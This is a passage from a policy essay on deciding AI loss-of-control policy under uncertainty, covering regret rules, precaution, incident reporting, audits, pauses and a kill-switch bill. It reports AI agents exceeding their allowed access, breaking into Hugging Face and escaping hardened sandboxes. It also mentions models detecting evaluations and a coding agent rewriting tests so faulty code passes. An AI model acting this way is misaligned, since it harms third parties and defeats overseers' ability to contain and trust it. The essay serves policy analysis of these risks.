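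In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage criticised Wald's rule as too pessimistic and suggested another, minimax regret. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss that any option would have given. If the danger is serious, the ban has the smallest loss, 50, so doing nothing has a regret of 950. The rule picks the option whose worst regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if serious | Regret if slight | Worst regret | Worst regret if staged measures work less well |
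|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 950 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Staged measures | 150 | 10 | 150 | 250 |
| Ban | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Minimax regret therefore picks staged measures. The last column shows what happens if their loss under serious danger is 300 instead of 200, meaning that they prevent 70% of the damage instead of 80%. Their worst regret rises to 250, and the rule picks the ban, even though nobody has changed their estimate of the danger. The expected-loss rule also shifts towards the ban, which now becomes the better choice when the probability of serious danger is above about 43%, instead of about 56%.

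When witnesses disagree about the probability of doom, an official should also ask them how well moderate measures would work. That question may be easier to study, because engineers can test whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent without first settling what a superintelligent one would want.

One weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the result. In the version where staged measures lose 300, the rule picks the ban. Someone now proposes subsidies for faster AI development, which would bring a gain of 100 if the danger is slight and a loss of 2,000 if it is serious. The subsidies have a worst regret of 1,950, so the rule rejects them. But their gain of 100 is now the best possible result under slight danger, which raises the ban's worst regret to 300. The worst regret for staged measures stays at 250, so the rule now picks them instead.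 Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the outcome, even by adding a proposal that has no chance of being chosen.

Climate researchers have used the rule on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 versions of an economic climate model, built from published work, to look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across possible futures. It found that allowing for errors in the models favoured faster emissions cuts. Nobody has 100 published models of how AI systems might escape control, so an official who applied the rule to AI would depend much more on guesswork.

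### The precautionary principle

Politicians are more likely to have heard of the precautionary principle, which has many versions. Under the weak form, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay protective measures. The strong form treats uncertainty as a reason to act, so the government must take serious measures to prevent any serious harm that nobody can rule out.

Few people object to the weak form. A legislator who accepts it cannot reject a bill merely because the science is unfinished, but still has to decide whether the bill is any good.

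The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precautions. A ban on advanced AI might delay a cure for a deadly disease, or leave a hostile government with the only powerful systems. Nobody can rule out these harms either, so the principle forbids both the ban and inaction. People who find the principle clear are usually applying it to only one of the dangers.

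In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by treating it as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and limiting when it applies. He borrowed three conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

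In the example, these conditions could rule out doing nothing if the loss of 1,000 stands for something like extinction. They don't favor a ban over staged measures, because the worst loss under staged measures is no larger than under a ban. A ban might also fail the second condition, since a patient waiting for a new medicine would care a great deal about what the ban prevented. But if staged measures could fail completely, they could lead to the same unacceptable outcome as doing nothing, and the case for a ban would be much stronger.

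*There is no core to precaution* replies to Gardiner that no single formula captures what careful people do, and offers a handful of practices from navigation instead. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* sums up the instinct behind the precautionary tradition in the maxim "Live to fight another day". A country that survives its mistakes can correct them, which is a reason to worry more about irreversible losses than about large but recoverable ones.

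### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Expected loss can justify almost any sacrifice if the possible harm is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet.

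The probabilities in dispute are not minute, so some doubters have a weak objection to the general worry about AI when they say that warnings of extinction also use a huge harm to make up for a lack of evidence. Even the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100 is higher than the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in a century, and Congress paid for a search for such asteroids.

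The objection works better against some arguments for particular measures. A campaigner might admit that a bill would reduce the chance of extinction by only one in a billion, then justify it by multiplying that chance by trillions of future lives. The same arithmetic would support the opposite bill, since a restriction might have an equally tiny chance of provoking a war or blocking the technology that would have saved everyone. Without evidence about which chance is larger, policymakers can't use the calculation to choose between the bills.

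The usual remedy is to require that a scenario meet a threshold of plausibility. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that people should not take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe", and lists several names for this threshold, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Dominitz and Manski describe two errors in listing scenarios. People may dismiss possibilities that the evidence does not exclude, or ignore credible evidence and treat nearly everything as possible.

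Setting the threshold is harder. Applying a numerical cut-off, such as one in a million, requires the disputed probability. Anyone could also get a danger under the cut-off by splitting it into many narrow scenarios and dismissing them one at a time. An official can instead ask how the danger would come about and what evidence shows that the steps can happen, at least on a small scale. Loss of control does fairly well on this test, because the break-in at Hugging Face gave real examples of most of the steps, though not of an attempted takeover.

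Narayanan and Kapoor still class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero. They argue that companies would give a system important work only after it had proved reliable in less critical settings, and would immediately shut down and redesign a system that behaved badly there. The events of July 2026 count partly against this argument. The agents took access nobody had given them, and OpenAI had restarted its tests two days after fixing the flaws that earlier agents had used. A speculative risk can still pass the plausibility threshold, because passing means only that the danger belongs in the loss table.

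### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision making starts with the policies instead of a forecast. It tests each policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts this with the usual approach of predicting the future and then acting on the prediction. Under deep uncertainty, people using the usual approach tend either to deadlock because they can't agree on the assumptions, or to confidently adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

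In the invented example, a minister might decide that any loss up to 250 is acceptable. Doing nothing fails whenever the danger is serious. Staged measures pass as long as they prevent at least three-quarters of the damage. A ban passes unless the benefits it gives up are worth more than 250. The minister then knows what to find out about each policy, and can improve a policy before choosing it. For instance, the government could agree in advance what would show that staged measures were failing, and plan to tighten them if that happened.

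The method does not avoid every dispute about probability. Somebody has to choose which futures to consider and how much loss to accept, and with a limit of 150, neither staged measures nor the ban would pass in every case. If a policy fails in three futures out of 100, the official still has to ask how likely those three are, because counting them assumes that every future is equally likely. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* concludes that none of the methods for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer.

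### How much evidence to require

Legislators also have to decide how strong the evidence should be before they act. Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, arises mainly because scientists cannot yet reliably predict or explain what AI models do, and because developers have information that outsiders lack. A law could make companies share what they know, but it couldn't fill the gaps in scientific understanding. The dilemma is worse because major legislation usually takes years, so a legislature that begins only when the evidence is conclusive will finish long afterwards.

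*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of the risks they address, because a major law based on a poor understanding could do more harm than good. A group of computer scientists and policy scholars published it in September 2024, during an argument over a Californian AI safety bill that the governor then vetoed. They asked researchers to study marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of existing technologies such as search engines. This test is useful for misuse, since a terrorist might find the same instructions online, but it helps less with loss of control, because a search engine does not pursue goals of its own.

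They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a model gaining a specific ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will arise might still agree on what to do if it does. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared this to the "if-then commitments" that some AI companies had adopted, which require certain safeguards if a model has a certain ability. Such a plan depends on people recognising the condition and acting on it. OpenAI's staff received an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but advised against stopping the run.

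*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before acting can prevent people from gathering that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

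The central distinction Casper and colleagues draw is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since documentation and reporting requirements produce the missing evidence.

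They expect two objections. The first is that paperwork is a burden, and they reply that major developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that process rules lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how a democracy ought to work. That reply is a little too simple, because a new regulator may want to expand its powers whatever the information shows. The argument is still strong for rules that are cheap to follow and that a legislature can repeal.

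Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that a particular request for evidence is insincere. A careful scientist and a company trying to delay regulation may use the same words.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more transparency, early-warning systems and reports of harm, and applied their high standard only to highly committal policies. But they mostly called for more study of what companies should have to disclose, while Casper and colleagues wanted governments to start requiring disclosure. In terms of the loss table, they disagree about whether the loss from such rules is as low as 10 if the danger is slight.

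A legislature's standard also depends on what it accepts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms. A legislature that accepted only observed harms could not have evidence to justify preventing the first catastrophe of a new kind.

Some hope that experts will settle the matter. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that the leading machine-learning conference organise a consensus process like the one climate scientists use, with dissent recorded. Narayanan and Kapoor think that consensus on AI risk is unlikely, because the two sides differ in their whole view of the technology, not just over particular facts. Legislators would be unwise to wait for consensus before acting. *Governing frontier general-purpose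 AI in the public sector* (2026) suggests that public bodies act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results, and revise their controls. Revision is the weak point of this approach. Officials who had spent heavily on the year 2000 problem, for example, had little reason to change course when the evidence changed.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that compromising between divided experts may not work here. Limiting advanced AI to a few closely watched companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and make many services depend on the same few models. Spreading AI widely would reduce those dangers but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. A mix of the two policies might not protect against either danger.

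They recommend resilience, which means preparing for harms in advance to limit the damage they do. Much of this consists of "no regret" policies, which they expect to help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something much more dangerous. "No regret" is a slight overstatement, because any policy costs money that a government could have spent elsewhere. But a policy that costs little and helps in every scenario will do well under nearly all the rules above.

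The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety. He argues that AI's risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm occurs, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that restrictions would delay others from getting dangerous abilities by a few months at most.

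That reply deals mainly with misuse and is less convincing about loss of control. If a company's own agents break into another firm, the company is directly responsible in a way it isn't when a criminal misuses its model. Restricting the company is therefore less extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. Resilience also works best against harms people can recover from, and loss of control may not be one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to publish their models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing those proposals cautiously and being ready to change course.

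Resilience is also politically difficult. Mengesha points out that it benefits society broadly but burdens the few who must slow down or pay for spare capacity, so companies tend to provide too little of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has done little even where both sides agree.

### When to wait

Waiting is worthwhile if it brings information that could change the decision. In the earlier example, the minister puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, and staged measures have an expected loss of 29. A perfect test would let the minister ban the most capable systems if the danger was serious and do nothing if it was slight. This would cut the expected loss to 5, so the test would be worth up to 24.

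Less accurate tests are worth much less. A test that is right 95% of the time would be worth about 10, and one that is right 80% of the time would be worth nothing. With the 80% test, a bad result would raise the minister's estimate to about 31% and a good result would lower it to about 3%, but staged measures are the best choice at either figure. Before paying for a study or postponing a vote to wait for one, an official should ask which result would change the decision. The accuracy of AI tests is a particular worry because models often detect that they are being tested.

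Research also can't resolve every kind of uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose path astronomers could determine with more observations, with nuclear war, where the uncertainty in a 10% forecast comes mostly from events that haven't happened yet. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid, which makes research on it worthwhile. But the danger from AI also depends on how companies and governments will behave, which research can't settle in advance.

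Whether waiting is safe depends on how soon the danger could strike. Suppose a perfect test will be ready in a year, and the minister can either do nothing until then or adopt staged measures for the year at a cost of 10. If there is a 5% chance that a serious danger would strike within the year, doing nothing has an expected loss of about 10, compared with about 16 for staged measures. If the chance is 20%, the expected losses are 24 for doing nothing and about 18 for staged measures. Staged measures have the lower expected loss once the chance exceeds about 12%. These figures also depend on a ban working as well next year as it would today. If a company might publish its model's weights in the meantime, which nobody could recall, the case for waiting is weaker.

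While the probabilities are disputed, a government can prepare so that later action is easier. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for keeping options open. It assumes a real possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and profound uncertainty about what such systems would do and how society should respond. Anyone who rejects the first assumption has less reason to pay for the preparation. The paper adds that uncertainty makes delay tempting, but that delay has its own risks. Emergency powers held in reserve are also risky, because a later government could use them for another purpose.

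## Measures that do not depend on settling the dispute

A robust measure is a policy that gives acceptable results under several conflicting views of the risk. Someone who expects an AI takeover and someone who sees AI companies as ordinary firms that cut corners will both want to hear about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, so both can support a law that makes companies report such incidents. A ban on the most capable systems is harder to agree on, because it makes sense only if the danger is serious.

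American states have passed several reporting and auditing laws, while the main federal bills are still pending. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of the two House bills. The table shows the status of these laws and bills at the start of December 2026.

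| Law or bill | Main contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal oversight that overrides some state laws | Before the House, with a revision promised |
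| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Federal power to order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Senator Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Emergency shut-off | Not passed; Rand Paul's objection stopped it on 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI | Before Congress, with long odds |

The federal bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Ted Lieu wants his kill-switch bill to pass before that. If it doesn't, he will be better placed to pass it in January, when Democrats take control of the House and he becomes their fourth-ranking leader there.

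### Incident reports and published frameworks

An incident-reporting law sets a deadline for companies to tell the government that something has gone seriously wrong. California allows 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. Neither deadline would have made much difference in July, because OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the break-in about a day after learning that the agents were its own. But Helen Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, points out that no policy then in place would have required either company to tell the public, or even the government. Toner used to sit on OpenAI's board and now runs a research centre at Georgetown University.

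The definition of an incident therefore matters more than the deadline. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. A legislator who wants to hear about the next case needs a definition that includes it.

Requiring reports does little harm if the danger is slight. Companies need a few staff to write the reports, and some will be embarrassed by them. They can fairly object that an early report may reveal a weakness nobody has fixed yet, which is a reason to let them report in confidence first and publish later. If the definition of what must be reported is too broad, officials may get thousands of trivial reports and miss the serious one.

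A safety framework states which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California requires large developers to publish one and follow it. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them as long as they publish their reasons within 30 days, so the duty is only as specific as the developer makes it. A company may also have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, including those under the European Union's AI Act. Its older Preparedness Framework describes its own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. An official should ask which one the company can be fined for breaking. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies the law covers.

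The most prominent objection is that fifty states could pass fifty versions of the same law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of a revised version that would override weaker state laws and keep stricter ones. The new text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu would also accept a federal minimum but would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

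### Auditors and outside investigators

Companies write their own reports and frameworks, so someone else has to check them. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor does not need an opinion about superintelligence to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether the staff who receive an alarm have the authority to act on it.

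Auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they check pays them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and Enron later collapsed in a fraud scandal. AI auditing is also new, with few experienced practitioners and no settled standards. OpenAI's *AI policy window* backs one Californian bill on standards for AI auditors and another on independent safety assessments. Such rules can favour large companies over small rivals, though New York avoids much of that problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

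Unlike auditors, who come on a schedule, investigators come after an accident and need to choose which evidence to examine. American air-accident investigators don't need an airline's permission to look at a wreck. METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, and OpenAI gave it six days and access to one incident. Kokotajlo told the Senate that several groups of agents had gone rogue and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. He compared METR's position to visiting Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

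Companies can object that investigators will see trade secrets, and that every outsider with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to reach it. These are better reasons to vet the investigators and limit what they may publish than to let the company choose what they see.

### Models that companies use themselves

By the summer of 2026, the White House was in effect requiring companies to test their most capable models before releasing them widely. Toner thinks this leaves an "enormous blind spot", because companies also use their newest models internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test required only before release would not have covered it.

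Toner suggests regularly running the existing tests on the best model inside each company, perhaps every three months. In the longer run, she would borrow from other industries. Government regulators called resident examiners work inside large banks, and laboratories must meet stricter standards to handle more dangerous germs.

California's law slightly reduces the blind spot Toner describes by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But a company's summary of its own assessment is a poor substitute for a test.

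OpenAI's recent changes give some idea of what stricter containment costs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If it covered half of a company's computing, the total computing bill would rise by about 10%. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company also moved its training offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate whatever runs inside them), reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

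These flaws did less harm in a deliberate test than they could have done in another company's servers. They also suggest that legislators should not write a single sandbox design into law, because a model may find a hole in it a year later. Legislators could instead require companies to keep attacking their own containment and to report any flaws they find. Yann LeCun, who blames leaky sandboxes for the year's incidents, has as much reason to support such a rule as Kokotajlo does.

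### Liability and whistleblowers

Liability rules determine who pays when a company's AI system harms someone outside the company. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the company holds the records. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the system caused the harm. Companies tend to prefer negligence, because strict liability would make them pay even for accidents they had taken reasonable care to prevent.

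People who think the danger is slight have good reason to like liability, since a company whose systems hurt nobody pays little more than its insurance premiums. Liability offers less to people who think the danger is serious, because courts act after the harm and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing more.

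Liability also depends on victims being willing to sue. Klonick notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team after the attack and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had carried it out by themselves. OpenAI then brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted users. A small company may often prefer to stay on good terms with a large one rather than sue it.

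Whistleblower protection is probably the cheapest measure. California forbids companies to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. The protection applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might not qualify. A report to a regulator reveals much less than a post on social media, which should ease companies' worries about leaks. Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner all warned the public after leaving their jobs. A good law would let the government hear from such people while they still work at the company and can see what is going on.

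### Expertise inside government

The senators who could not check a witness's answers at the September hearing would have benefited from their own technical advisers. Congress had such advisers from 1972 to 1995 in the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote studies for both parties under a board divided equally between them. In 1984 it published a paper on Reagan's missile defence plan by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to base national policy on. The plan's supporters were furious, but Congress had received independent technical advice, which Reagan seems to have lacked.

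The office cost about $20 million a year, and a new Republican majority closed it to save money. Critics had also complained that its studies often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Such delays would be a more serious problem with AI, which can change a good deal in the time it takes to write a long study.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works faster because it tests models itself, though it relies on the companies' cooperation. By January 2026 it had tested more than 30 frontier models and was backing a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, according to *AI Systems* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a record of a House of Lords debate. Its advice can reach the top of government quickly. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November in which AISI's leaders told Prime Minister Andy Burnham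 that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Burnham took up the warning in Parliament the next day.

An official still has to weigh such advice. An institute that studies AI dangers may attract people who already believe in them, and its budget would be harder to justify if it kept finding nothing. Government experts also make mistakes, as AISI did in July when models it was testing targeted real people. But AISI then published a detailed account of what went wrong, and ministers could question the staff responsible without asking a company's permission.

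### Promises made in advance

A government or company can also commit now to how it will respond later, in the form "if we observe this, we will do that". A complete commitment names who takes the measurement, who decides whether the condition has been met, and who may end the response.

People who disagree about the danger can sign the same commitment. Suppose a company promises to pause training for six months if one of its models copies itself to outside computers without permission, and a pause would cost $10 billion. A director who thinks there is a 1% chance of this expects the promise to cost $100 million. A director who thinks the chance is 30% expects it to cost $3 billion, but also expects the pause to be very valuable.

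Mengesha finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such triggers, with named decision-makers and promises to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. But the companies apply the triggers internally, and there are gaps in what they cover. None, for example, covers a model that escapes but cannot improve itself. Anthropic has also proposed that a developer could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without them. This is also an if-then commitment, but it makes everyone less safe when one company misbehaves.

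OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show why it matters who judges whether the conditions for a pause have been met. The company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its newest models for two weeks, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and decided when the new safeguards were good enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it was also rewriting the framework at the time. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's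 being responsible* that customers were using Astra by 11 September.

On 20 September OpenAI paused again because a research model had gained limited internet access. That pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Both pauses delayed the company in a close race, which is some evidence that it was sincere. But its work in August had not blocked every route to the internet. Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Nobody outside the two companies had the authority to decide whether either was right.

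OpenAI's new procedure is more exact. Its monitoring tools should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If its safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A pause within an hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. But the people who decide whether an alarm is false still work for OpenAI. In June, staff investigated a real alarm and advised that the run could continue. They could do the same under the new rule.

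To make such plans comparable across companies, Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a list of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. They might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Companies also have a better reason for caution, which is that a trigger that is too sensitive produces false alarms, and people then press to relax it.

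### Bans and slowdowns

All the measures so far depend on people noticing a problem while they can still fix it. Those who are alarmed reply that people may not always be able to do so. Kokotajlo told the Senate that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, that their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and that they are getting better at hacking, which could help them hide evidence. If companies automate AI research, he expects groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Humans would then rely on the agents to explain what is happening, as a board of directors relies on its staff. He sees an even chance of such automation by the end of 2028, the year of the first audits in Illinois.

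His proposal to cut the share of computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI use for AI research would free some for safety work and for customers, who would pay lower prices. It would be easier to reverse than a ban, because a government could raise or lower the share as evidence came in. But an inspector would have to decide what counts as research. Training a better coding assistant, for instance, serves customers and also speeds up the company's own researchers, so companies would have a strong incentive to classify it as product work.

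Companies could slow down voluntarily, and several of their leaders have said they would if others did too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, records such statements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In September, Sam Altman discussed a joint pause with OpenAI's staff. If each company is waiting for the others, a U.S. law might help by binding all the American companies at once, but it would not bind Chinese ones.

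Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their bill would ban it permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some AI company employees support the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take the gamble.

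The best criticism of the bill concerns its wording. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the ban also covers any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate research, so their bill would apparently make it a crime to possess those models. Reason opposes most new government departments, but this objection relies on the sponsors' own words. If the permanent ban already covers today's leading models, the temporary pause would add little.

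In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and hoped that some Republicans would support it. A narrower bill would be easier to defend, but it would still have to specify how much help from AI makes a research project illegal.

Opponents also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban outside the United States. Sanders answers that Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty let inspectors visit missile sites. Inspectors could also visit the large data centres that hold the tens of thousands of specialised chips leading models need, but it is harder to tell what a chip is computing than to count missiles. The harms of a ban and of waiting are also hard to compare. A permanent ban would give up whatever superintelligence could have achieved in medicine and everything else, even if the danger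 is slight. But a few more years of incident reports might only document how people lost control if the danger is serious and close.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a bill with the same aim. Few bills pass without ministers' support, because British governments control most of Parliament's time. Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles before any British law devoted to AI.

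Prime Minister Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote as it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out the core principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's contents. Governments could sign most of this without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

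The principle of human control is hard to enforce. G20 declarations are not binding, and Cappelletti reports that Donald Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI. "Human control" also needs a definition. Without one, a welfare ministry could satisfy the principle by being able to switch off its AI system, even if it could no longer pay claims with the system off.

### A worked case: the AI Kill Switch Act

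In July, Rep. Ted Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, presented the AI Kill Switch Act as an answer to two incidents, the break-in and the Commerce Department's use of export law in June to restrict Anthropic's models (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). An official can test that claim by reading the bill, which is only 15 pages long.

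The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. If the department's secretary determined that an incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The bill is therefore suited to cases in which a system already serving customers misbehaves and its operator knows but cannot or will not stop it. Skynet's operators are in roughly this position when they try to shut it down.

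The break-in was a different failure, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not know about the attack. The bill also may not have covered it. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the attack on another company's servers was no longer part of the test, but the text is unclear. The bill also covers only companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had not released the main model, and it released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, only in 2026. On a literal reading neither model qualifies, though a court might count revenue from all of a company's large models.

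The bill also fits the June case badly. The government worried then that a person had found a way around a model's safeguards, whereas most of the incidents the bill covers involve a system acting against its developer's intentions. The mismatch is less surprising given that the posted text is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The sponsors seem to have had a draft ready before the disclosure drew attention to the issue.

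Even if the danger is slight, the off switch itself would cost very little. Anthropic disabled two models in one night in June, and OpenAI says it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But companies that publish their models' weights cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

The reporting duty could cost more. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This is usually called misalignment, and it includes a coding agent that rewrites a customer's tests so that its faulty program passes. A company with millions of users might have to report such cases constantly.

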